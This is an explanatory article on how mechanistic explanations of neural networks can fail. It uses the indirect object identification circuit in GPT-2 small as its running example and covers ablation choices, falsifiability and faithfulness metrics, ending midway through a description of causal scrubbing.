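# What Would Count as Failure of Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

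## What a mechanistic explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying its internal parts and the steps they carry out. Its results are claims about particular networks, such as that one part detects a repeated word or that another copies a name to the output. Such claims can be wrong, and the field has not settled how to tell when they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, puts evaluation methods among the field's most pressing open problems.

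Researchers usually develop a mechanistic explanation in three steps. They divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation. If the proposal fails the test, researchers have to change either the division or the description, and the test alone rarely shows which.

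### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation. It starts with numbers that encode an input, such as a piece of text, and combines them with other numbers, called weights, over many layers to produce numbers that encode an output. Developers choose the layout of the calculation and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, adjusting them little by little so that the outputs better fit the training examples. Developers can do this without understanding the resulting calculation, and Sharkey and colleagues note that they almost never understand it.

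The example here is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Like most language models since, it is a transformer. At every token position it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each part of the model reads from this list and adds its result to it.

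Most of the computation happens in attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It compares a query computed at the current position with a key computed at each earlier position, gives more weight to the positions where the two match well (it "attends" to them), and copies over a transformed version of the information there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A neuron works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each layer has one block of neurons, called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The numbers that heads and neurons produce are called activations, and they change with the input while the model's weights stay the same.

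Anyone can download GPT-2 small, read all of its roughly 124 million weights, and use them to compute every activation exactly. But predicting an output from the weights requires running the entire calculation. A reader can't tell from the weights which numbers mattered for an answer, or what to expect from an unfamiliar kind of input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers could inspect its weights from the start, but they understood only in retrospect that it used a method built on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves.

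A mechanistic explanation has to contain more information than a description of the network's behaviour, but much less than the full set of weights. Describing behaviour is not enough because models that behave similarly can compute their answers differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a test task. In another, the smallest sufficient set found had five heads, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%).

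### Circuits, features and superposition

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to an explanation, carries out one behaviour. If the whole network is represented as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a small piece of that graph. Because every part of a transformer writes to the same residual stream, nearly every part can influence every later one. Proposing a small circuit is therefore a strong claim, mostly that the connections left out contribute little to the behaviour.

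A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is a question". Researchers first hoped to find one feature per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now more often look for features as directions. A list of 768 activations is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a feature is present to the extent that the point lies far along the feature's direction. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that pushing the activations in that direction should change the model's behaviour in the matching way.

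According to the superposition hypothesis, individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and the overlap causes little interference when few features are active at once. The hypothesis is popular but unproven for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can also have several meanings when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

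Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rewrite an activation *h* as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises

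‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, with λ setting the balance. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for the attention output of each layer in GPT-2 small. Depending on the layer, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time on average. The autoencoder supplies only directions. People (or other models) supply the labels, by reading the passages on which a feature is most active, so each label is itself a small hypothesis.

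### Taking a part away

To learn whether a component matters, experimenters ablate it, meaning they replace its activation and see what changes. They have to choose a replacement value because later parts of the network need some number as input, and their choice affects the result.

Suppose a head outputs a single number. It outputs 14 on the prompt under study and 8, 10 and 12 (an average of 10) on three reference prompts. A later part subtracts 10 from whatever it receives and passes on the result as the score of the right answer. That score is normally 4 on the prompt under study.

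| Ablation | Head's output becomes | Score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 14 |
| Mean of the reference prompts | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Resample from one reference prompt | 8, 10 or 12 | −2, 0 or 2 | 6, 4 or 2 |

The head looks three and a half times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this by splitting an activation into a reference average and a varying part, here 10 + 4. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the 4. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant, which lets a researcher isolate one task without also breaking the model's grammar. Zero ablation lacks this justification, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026)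 notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

Mean and resample ablation agree on average in this example only because the later part does nothing but subtract. If it also turned negative results into zero, mean ablation would still give a score of 0, but the three resamples would give 0, 0 and 2, an average of about 0.67. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many different activations. It leans towards resampling because that method inserts only values the network really produces.

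In real models, the choice of ablation can make a large difference to a circuit's accuracy. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuit accuracy fell below 0.4% under zero ablation in every model of 410 million parameters or more. Under mean ablation, accuracy was between 14% and 68% across all the paper's models.

### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known language model circuit, which is in GPT-2 small. The model was already old in 2022, but later researchers have re-examined the circuit so often that its weak points are unusually well documented.

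The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 of them. Their explanation is that the model finds all the names so far, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attribute this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they divide into seven groups.

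| Group | Heads | Role on the sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
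| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take up the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced one head's output, along a single route, with its output on a prompt containing three unrelated names. Then they measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one shrank. It shrank a lot when they replaced the outputs of three heads along their direct routes to the model's output. To test whether these heads copy names, they simulated perfect attention to a name and checked whether that name was among the top five output tokens. It was in more than 95%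 of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They next looked for whatever steers the name movers, which led to the S-inhibition heads. Here they built altered prompts to separate two signals: which name occurs twice, and where its first mention stands. The right name's lead, in logits, came out close to

2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*,

where each variable is 1 if that signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and *name* is 0 if the name is random. So the place of the repeated name matters more than twice as much as its identity. This is a good deal more specific than "these heads are important", and it exposes the account to more ways of being wrong.

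To test the circuit as a whole, the team mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from sentences that contain three different names. Ordinary IOI sentences always repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. With the other heads ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's average lead for the right name.

### Four claims in one

An explanation like this one makes four claims: that it applies within a certain scope (here, two-name sentences from 15 templates), that certain components matter, that each of them plays a particular role, and that together they suffice to produce the behaviour. Papers tend to present all four together, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the others, and the later history of the IOI circuit includes examples of each failing more or less alone.

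An explanation can fail on scope, meaning that it doesn't cover every input on which the model solves the task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. The three-step procedure would discard both names and have nothing to output, yet GPT-2 small still favoured the right name about 89% of the time. When the researchers searched for the circuit behind this, they found all the original heads and 92% of the connections. The list of parts was still correct and most heads kept their roles, but the procedure doesn't explain how the model solves the task on these inputs. Repetition does have some effect, since in a similar test by Wang and colleagues a second mention of the right name raised the error rate from under 1% to 23%. None of these results count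 against the explanation within its original range.

The list of components can be wrong even when the circuit works. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. An explanation that names only one reproduces the behaviour perfectly and describes its parts correctly, but misses half the mechanism. Something similar happened with their own circuit. A 13-head version, without the backup heads, the negative heads and three others, matched the full model about as well as the 26-head version did. The omission became apparent only when they knocked out further heads.

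Roles are probably the least secure of the four, since a role is a description in words and several descriptions can fit the same measurements. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these two heads on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general job. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score. With everything else the head does removed, 76.9% of its effect on the output remained. Wang and colleagues also expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Using sparse autoencoders, Kissane and colleagues found evidence that it instead encodes whether the name first appears before or after the word "and". Neither correction changed which heads are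 in the circuit.

A list of components can fail to be sufficient without missing any component of the kind it covers, because lists usually cover only one kind. The IOI circuit is a list of attention heads, and the experimenters left the MLPs running throughout. With all but the first MLP knocked out, the wrong name scores higher than the right one on average. The 26 heads could therefore be exactly the right heads, each with the right role, and still not do the task alone. Sufficiency also depends on which behavior the components are supposed to produce. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit matches nearly all of the model's correct answers but only about 15% of its mistakes. The circuit may be an acceptable account of how GPT-2 small gets the answer right, but it is a poor account of the model's overall behavior on the task.

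### One output, one behaviour, a whole model

Mechanistic explanations also vary widely in scope. Some cover only a single run, explaining why a model gave one particular answer. Barez and colleagues call the search for such explanations query-level circuit discovery. It typically produces a graph of the features active on one prompt and how they influence each other. The graph can be correct for that prompt without implying anything about other prompts.

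The IOI circuit is a task-level explanation, which covers a behaviour over a set of inputs. For this kind of explanation, researchers average their measurements over many prompts. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in individual sentences, but it can hide prompts on which the model does something entirely different, so a good task-level explanation may still be false of a given output.

Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model, and collecting circuits for one task after another would not produce one. The label "name mover" describes what a head does on IOI sentences, but when Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, they estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. McDougall and colleagues come closest, since their account is meant to hold across all the text the model trained on, but it covers only one head. An explanation of the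 whole model would also be much easier to refute, because it would have to be right about every task. Evidence that the IOI circuit is wrong would count against it, but would not affect a separate explanation of how GPT-2 small compares dates.

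## False, incomplete and untestable explanations

A mechanistic explanation can fail in three ways. It is false if it makes a wrong prediction about inputs within its scope. It is incomplete if it is correct but leaves out something that helps cause the behaviour. It is untestable if no possible result would count against it. Researchers have to correct or drop a false explanation and add to an incomplete one. They have to reword an untestable one before they can test it.

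Claims about the IOI circuit can fail in each of these ways. In this circuit, the duplicate token heads and induction heads send a signal about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. Someone might claim that the signal carries the name itself, such as "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with their outputs on sentences that repeat a different name in the same position. If the claim were right, the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one should have shrunk about as much as it does when the S-inhibition heads are changed directly. It shrank by less than 8% of that amount. When they changed the repeated name's position instead, it shrank by at least 88% of that amount. The claim is therefore false for IOI sentences, while the rival claim, that the signal carries a position, passed a test it could have failed.

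The list of 26 heads is incomplete, according to a test that Wang and colleagues designed themselves. If a circuit contains every head that matters, knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the full model should do the same damage to both. Write *F* for the right name's average lead, *C* for the circuit, *M* for the model and *K* for the heads to knock out. Then

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

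should be small for every set *K* drawn from the circuit. There are about 67 million such sets, too many to try. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when the researchers used a search procedure that built up *K* one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09 logits, compared with a lead of 3.56 in the intact model. Something outside the 26 heads evidently matters once certain heads are gone. This doesn't contradict the roles that the explanation gives to the heads it lists. Barez and colleagues treat such gaps as normal, and put the share of variation in behaviour that a circuit typically explains at 60–80%.

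The explanation would be untestable if it defined the IOI circuit as whichever heads affect performance on IOI sentences, because any other head found to matter would then join the circuit. Untested claims are easily mistaken for untestable ones. Wang and colleagues guess that the backup name movers exist because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any of them. They didn't test this, and nobody could settle it by studying GPT-2 small alone. But the guess suggests that models trained without dropout shouldn't compensate for lost parts in this way, and *The Hydra Effect* later reported that they do.

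### What a claim rules out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that falsifiability distinguishes scientific claims from other claims. He started from the fact that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while one black swan refutes it. A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it, and the more observations it rules out, the more informative it is about the world. Passing a test doesn't prove a theory, because a later test could still refute it.

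A single example proves a claim that something exists, but no failed search refutes it. Interpretability researchers make many claims of this sort. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) asked whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain that answer afterwards. The cause was a planted sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. It made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations seldom mentioned it. Three methods of finding the sentence's influence inside the computation that produced the explanation all failed their controls in these models. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that the influence was "not established", because it might run through an untested layer or direction. Experiments can refute the claim that a particular direction in a particular layer carries the influence,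 but for practical purposes they can't refute the claim that the influence is somewhere in the computation.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied Popper's standard to the field and found that much of it built intuitions instead of testing hypotheses. One of their two case studies is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the ears in a picture it classified as a cat. Other researchers had found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomised all the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, gave similar pictures. A map that would look the same whatever the network had learned can't be evidence of what it learned.

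Leavitt and Morcos's other case study concerns pictures of what single neurons respond to. A neuron might respond most strongly to images of random static, yet a procedure that computes its ideal input could return a plain grey square. They want researchers to keep using intuition as a source of hypotheses, but to state what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were wrong. The IOI paper does much better by this standard than saliency maps do. Its claim that a head copies names implies a high score on the paper's copying test, where an average head scores low.

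Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. In their view, mechanistic interpretability is the study of explanations with four properties:

- Model-level: they concern the network itself and not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a token from the scores.
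- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, step by step.
- Falsifiable: they yield predictions that experiments can test.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation requires a causal chain with no unexplained gaps. Taken strictly, it would exclude most of the field's best work, including the IOI circuit, which has several such gaps. The definition works better as a description of what researchers aim for.

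They also explain what would make an explanation true. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the model's own at each layer. (They separately conjecture that people can understand such an explanation, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.) So an explanation could predict every output correctly and still be false. This standard is useful, but many explanations are too vague to be tested against it. "Discard any name that occurs twice" doesn't imply any particular activations until someone specifies how the network stores a name and what discarding it would look like in numbers.

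*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates four families of current methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models (networks trained to decide by way of concepts that experts have labelled) | Yes | Maybe | No |
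| Attention (reading explanations off attention weights) | No | No | No |
| Probing (training a second model to read a property from activations) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Only networks that developers build to be interpretable get a clear "yes" for falsifiability, and building one is a different project from explaining a network after training. The ratings are Lee and colleagues' judgements rather than counts of papers, and circuits don't have their own row. In the text, they say that causal and mechanistic work does better than the pictures that Leavitt and Morcos criticised, and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable.

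Three complaints about causal methods are that changing a feature often affects unrelated behaviours, that the same change works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and that several features can seem to control one behaviour. Only the third is a problem of testability. If a researcher predicts that strengthening a feature will change only one behaviour, and it changes four, the prediction was falsifiable and the test showed that it was false.

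### Sketches, possible mechanisms and actual ones

Biologists have long worked with explanations that are only partly right and incomplete, and philosophers of science have developed a vocabulary for them. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) proposed that neurobiology and molecular biology work by discovering and describing mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as they would an organism, by identifying the working parts and finding out how their activities fit together.

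Philosophers of mechanism draw two distinctions that are easily confused. The first is about detail. A mechanism sketch leaves gaps, and often covers them with filler words such as "processes", "encodes" or "inhibits", which describe what a part achieves but not how. The second is about evidence, and separates how-possibly accounts, which describe a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually accounts, which describe the one that does. A very detailed account may be only a how-possibly account, and a true account may have many gaps.

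The standard example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that described the impulse very accurately and gave good predictions. They didn't think the equations explained it, because they didn't know how the cell's membrane changes its permeability to sodium and potassium. Later researchers filled in the mechanism by discovering the protein channels that open and close in the membrane.

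The three-step procedure for IOI (find the names, discard any that repeat, output the one that is left) began as a how-possibly account. It would solve the task, but that is no evidence that GPT-2 small uses it. The path patching experiments moved it towards a how-actually account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it are still a sketch. They don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They didn't check in the weights whether the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens, or investigate how the induction heads produce a position signal, a role those heads were not known for.

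A gap in an explanation becomes an error when the explanation includes a claim that the missing part would contradict. For example, finding another head that contributes to the task would falsify "only these 26 heads contribute" but not "these 26 heads contribute." Wang and colleagues said that they left the MLPs running, so the MLPs are a gap in their account. If they had written that the attention heads do the task by themselves, the MLPs would have made that claim false.

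Filler words make an explanation harder to judge, because a vague claim is hard to contradict. "S-inhibition" could mean that a head lowers the attention paid to one name, or to one position, or that it raises the attention paid to everything else. If researchers accept any of these as confirmation, filling in the details can never reveal an error, so the sketch is untestable. Wang and colleagues avoided this by separating the name signal from the position signal and measuring both.

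### What a failed test refutes

On Wang and colleagues' account, the three name movers put the right name into the output. Knocking out all three reduced the right name's lead by only 5%, although the account seems to imply that this should ruin the circuit's performance. On a simple reading of Popper, this result refutes the claim, but Wang and colleagues kept it for good reasons.

The general difficulty is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. The name movers are an example.

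1. A hypothesis *H* about a network doesn't imply any experimental result by itself. "The name movers copy the right name to the output" contains nothing about ablation.
2. To get a prediction *O*, researchers have to add auxiliary assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. In this case they assume that mean ablation removes the heads' information without doing other damage, that the remaining heads carry on as before, and that the lead in logits is a good measure of the behaviour.
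3. *H* and the auxiliary assumptions together imply *O*, a large fall in the lead.
4. The experiment shows that *O* is false.
5. Therefore at least one of *H*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ is false, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

Duhem argued for this conclusion about physics. Quine went further and held that people can keep any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. The five steps show only that a failed prediction leaves a choice about which belief to change. They don't establish Quine's stronger claim, because some of the choices may be absurd or fail the next experiment.

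Wang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the remaining heads behave as before. They then looked for heads that directly affected the output after the knockout, and selected the eight with the strongest influence as the backup name movers. So they had evidence for the change besides the fact that it saved their hypothesis. Popper accepted a new auxiliary assumption only if it made the theory more testable, a rule that Imre Lakatos later developed into a way of judging whole research programmes. The assumption that backup heads exist meets this rule, because if it is true, knocking out both sets of heads should do much more damage than knocking out one.

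Sometimes a circuit fails a test because of the ablation method. As described above, circuits in larger models were almost never accurate under zero ablation but did far better under mean ablation. This is probably because zeros damage the rest of the model, but a researcher who tried only zero ablation would have concluded that the circuits were wrong. The ablation method can also let a flawed circuit pass. If Wang and colleagues had taken their averages from ordinary IOI sentences, a circuit that couldn't detect repetition might have passed.

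Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much an analyst's choices affect the conclusions. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings from published implementations, varying the ablation method, the prompts, the metric and four other choices. For the 7,561 combinations that yielded a circuit, a fixed rule turned the circuit into a short statement about how many components it had and which layers dominated. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, attributed it to late layers. Disagreement fell only to 70% when the analyses shared an ablation method, and to 59% when they shared a metric.

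These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because many of the circuits differed in size. Among circuits of equal size, when the statement was only about layers, disagreement was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. So the searches found something real about the model. But Mahale had decided beforehand that more than 20% would be too much for official documentation of an AI system. Even at 27%, analysts using reasonable settings would often contradict each other, and each could blame the other's settings.

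### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Researchers can suspect an auxiliary assumption only if they know they made it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the conditions under which their measurements would show that the proposed mechanism, and not some other, is the cause. For experiments that copy activations between runs, they list three conditions: the circuit must include every causal route, the intervention must not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive, and the metric must capture the behaviour of interest. The backup name movers clearly violate the second condition.

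Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including the IOI paper. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. By Lin and Liu's criteria, none included a test that could falsify an assumption, and three had a partial substitute, such as checking how sensitive the results were. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from those assumptions, and three more separated them only partly.

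The audit is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, and a single person coded them. They rate the IOI paper as having no falsifiability test, which seems too harsh, since Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test. Lin and Liu also say the circuit has 10 heads, when it has 26. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no sections on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell what sections the papers had. The audit does make a good case that prominent papers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but it can't show how common this is across the field.

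Lin and Liu want authors to provide a numbered list of their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the main ones failed. They anticipate the objection that this would become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should distinguish real tests from perfunctory checklists. A list of assumptions wouldn't solve the Duhem-Quine problem, because it doesn't identify which assumption failed. But authors would find it more awkward to introduce a new assumption after seeing the result.

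### Fixing the refutation condition in advance

Researchers can go further and state beforehand which result would make them give up a claim. Suppose the claim is that a certain attention head copies the names it attends to. The test is the copy score from the IOI paper, which is how often the name comes out among the top five tokens. The baseline is the average score of the model's other heads. A refutation condition could then read: *if the head's score does not exceed the baseline by at least 50 percentage points in at least two of three fresh samples of 1,000 names, the claim is false.*

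If the baseline is 20% and the head scores 96%, 94% and 97%, all three samples easily clear the bar and the claim stands. If it scores 75%, 64% and 61%, the margins are 55, 44 and 41 points, only one sample clears the bar, and the researchers have to give up the claim. Without the condition, they would probably have kept it, because 61% is about three times the baseline and it would be natural to report that the head "mostly" copies names. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical bars mainly on the grounds that researchers can't quietly weaken a claim that has missed one.

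The original name movers would easily pass a 50-point threshold. But their scores are already known, so the threshold would be a real test only for a head that nobody has measured. The choice of 50 also depends partly on the explanation's purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that guaranteeing a model's behaviour requires more precision than steering it approximately.

The condition takes its form from Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, a page on an unsigned website about evaluating circuits. In the site's own example, on subject-verb agreement, a component must beat a random-vector baseline by 0.10 in two of three runs. The site is more useful for templates than as an authority. For example, its *Case Study* of the IOI circuit gives 87% as the damage from ablating the circuit, but 87% is the share of the lead that the circuit keeps after everything else is ablated.

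A random baseline can also be too easy to beat. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a direction that seemed to represent the planted sentence had a larger effect than a comparable random direction in all three runs. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but with scrambled labels, so that it couldn't represent the sentence. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The claim would have passed a test that used only the random baseline. The choice of baseline is therefore another auxiliary assumption, and researchers should defend it before they run the test.

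Proposals of this kind are now common. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes preset tolerances for how much of the behaviour a circuit must preserve. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before the test data exist, then test it on models they haven't examined. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. Circuits built into a model by hand behaved as expected, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

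The opposite approach is to repair the circuit after every failure. Suppose a 26-head circuit falls short of the required faithfulness. The researchers add the head whose ablation did the most damage and test again on the same prompts. If the 27-head circuit fails too, they add another. This procedure can't end in a refutation, because in the worst case the circuit grows into the whole model, which is perfectly faithful to itself but explains nothing. Eftekharizadeh similarly argues that replacing one measuring method with another until one works is a search, and that its eventual success is not evidence.

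Adding components is sometimes the right response, however, and the backup name movers are an example. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to tell the difference, based on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They give an explanation *E* the score

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. An extra component has to improve the fit by more than it adds in complexity.

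By this measure, whether the eight backup heads improve the explanation depends on the data. On ordinary IOI sentences, they add complexity and almost no accuracy, since a circuit without them matched the model about as well. If the data include experiments that knock out the name movers, the backup heads account for a result that the smaller circuit gets badly wrong. Researchers using the score as a test therefore have to decide in advance whether their explanation covers the damaged model as well as the intact one.

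## Faithfulness tests and how they can mislead

A faithfulness test runs a circuit with everything else ablated and measures how closely its output matches the full model's. Automated search methods also use faithfulness scores to decide which connections to keep, so a flawed score affects which circuits researchers find as well as how they judge them.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest score is the gap between the right name's average lead in the full model and its average lead in the circuit. With *F*, *M* and *C* as before, it is

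|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|,

and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measured a lead of 3.56 logits in the full model and a gap of 0.46. The circuit's own lead was therefore 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 gives the 87% mentioned earlier.

The 13-head version of the circuit had a gap of only 0.1, keeping about 97% of the right name's lead. By this measure it is the better circuit, probably because the effects of the missing heads cancel out, with some raising the lead and others lowering it.

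Errors on different prompts can cancel out too. Suppose the model's lead is 3.5 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 7.5 on one and −0.5 on the other. Both average 3.5, so the gap between the averages is zero, but the circuit gets the second prompt wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* avoids this by taking the absolute difference on each prompt before averaging, which here gives a gap of 4.

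A raw gap is hard to compare across tasks, because 0.46 is small next to a lead of 3.56 but large next to a lead of 0.5. Researchers therefore often normalise the score, so that 1 stands for the intact model and 0 for a run without the relevant information. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the circuit's activations from the original ("clean") prompt, and computes

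recovery = (*g*_patched − *g*_corrupted) / (*g*_clean − *g*_corrupted),

where *g* is the lead in each run. If the lead is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after patching, recovery is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Asiaee counts anything above 1 as 1, so a circuit that overshoots the model gets full marks.

On IOI, the three name movers alone recovered 0.964 in Asiaee's test, and a 13-head circuit recovered 0.972. This doesn't mean that three heads can do the task, because their patched activations come from a run of the whole model and already contain the earlier heads' results. Wang and colleagues' test is harder because the circuit has to compute those activations itself.

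Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

*D*(*p*_M ‖ *p*_C) = Σ *p*_M(*t*) log [*p*_M(*t*) / *p*_C(*t*)],

summed over all tokens *t*. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 50%, "John" 2% and some third word 48%, while the circuit gives them 25%, 1% and 74%. "Mary" is 25 times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the lead is the same and the gap is zero. The divergence is about 0.15, because the circuit has shifted probability to the third word. Whether this matters depends on the explanation's scope: it is no failure if the explanation covers only the choice between the two names.

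None of these scores depends on the roles an explanation gives its components. If Wang and colleagues had called the name movers "date detectors", the circuit would still have kept 87% of the lead.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that does use the roles a hypothesis assigns to components. If a component computes only a certain property of the input, its activations on any two inputs that share the property should be interchangeable. The test makes every swap that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the model still performs well.

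Redwood Research's example is a model that takes three numbers and determines whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and component C doesn't matter. The test has four steps.

1. **State the hypothesis.** Researchers draw the model as a graph and the explanation as a smaller graph, and match each node of the explanation to a node of the model. "Is the first number greater than 3?" goes with A, and so on.
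2. **Find the equivalent inputs.** For A, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are equivalent, because both first numbers are greater than 3. For B they are not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
3. **Swap activations, working back from the output.** Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7), for which D should represent "yes". The researchers pick another "yes" input at random, say (8, 0, 4). For this input A should represent "yes" and B "no". They therefore take A's activation from a random input with a first number above 3, such as (9, 2, 1), and B's from one with a second number of 3 or less, such as (1, 3, 6). C's activation can come from any input. They also replace the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.
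4. **Measure the loss of performance.** They repeat this for many inputs and compare the average result with the intact model's.

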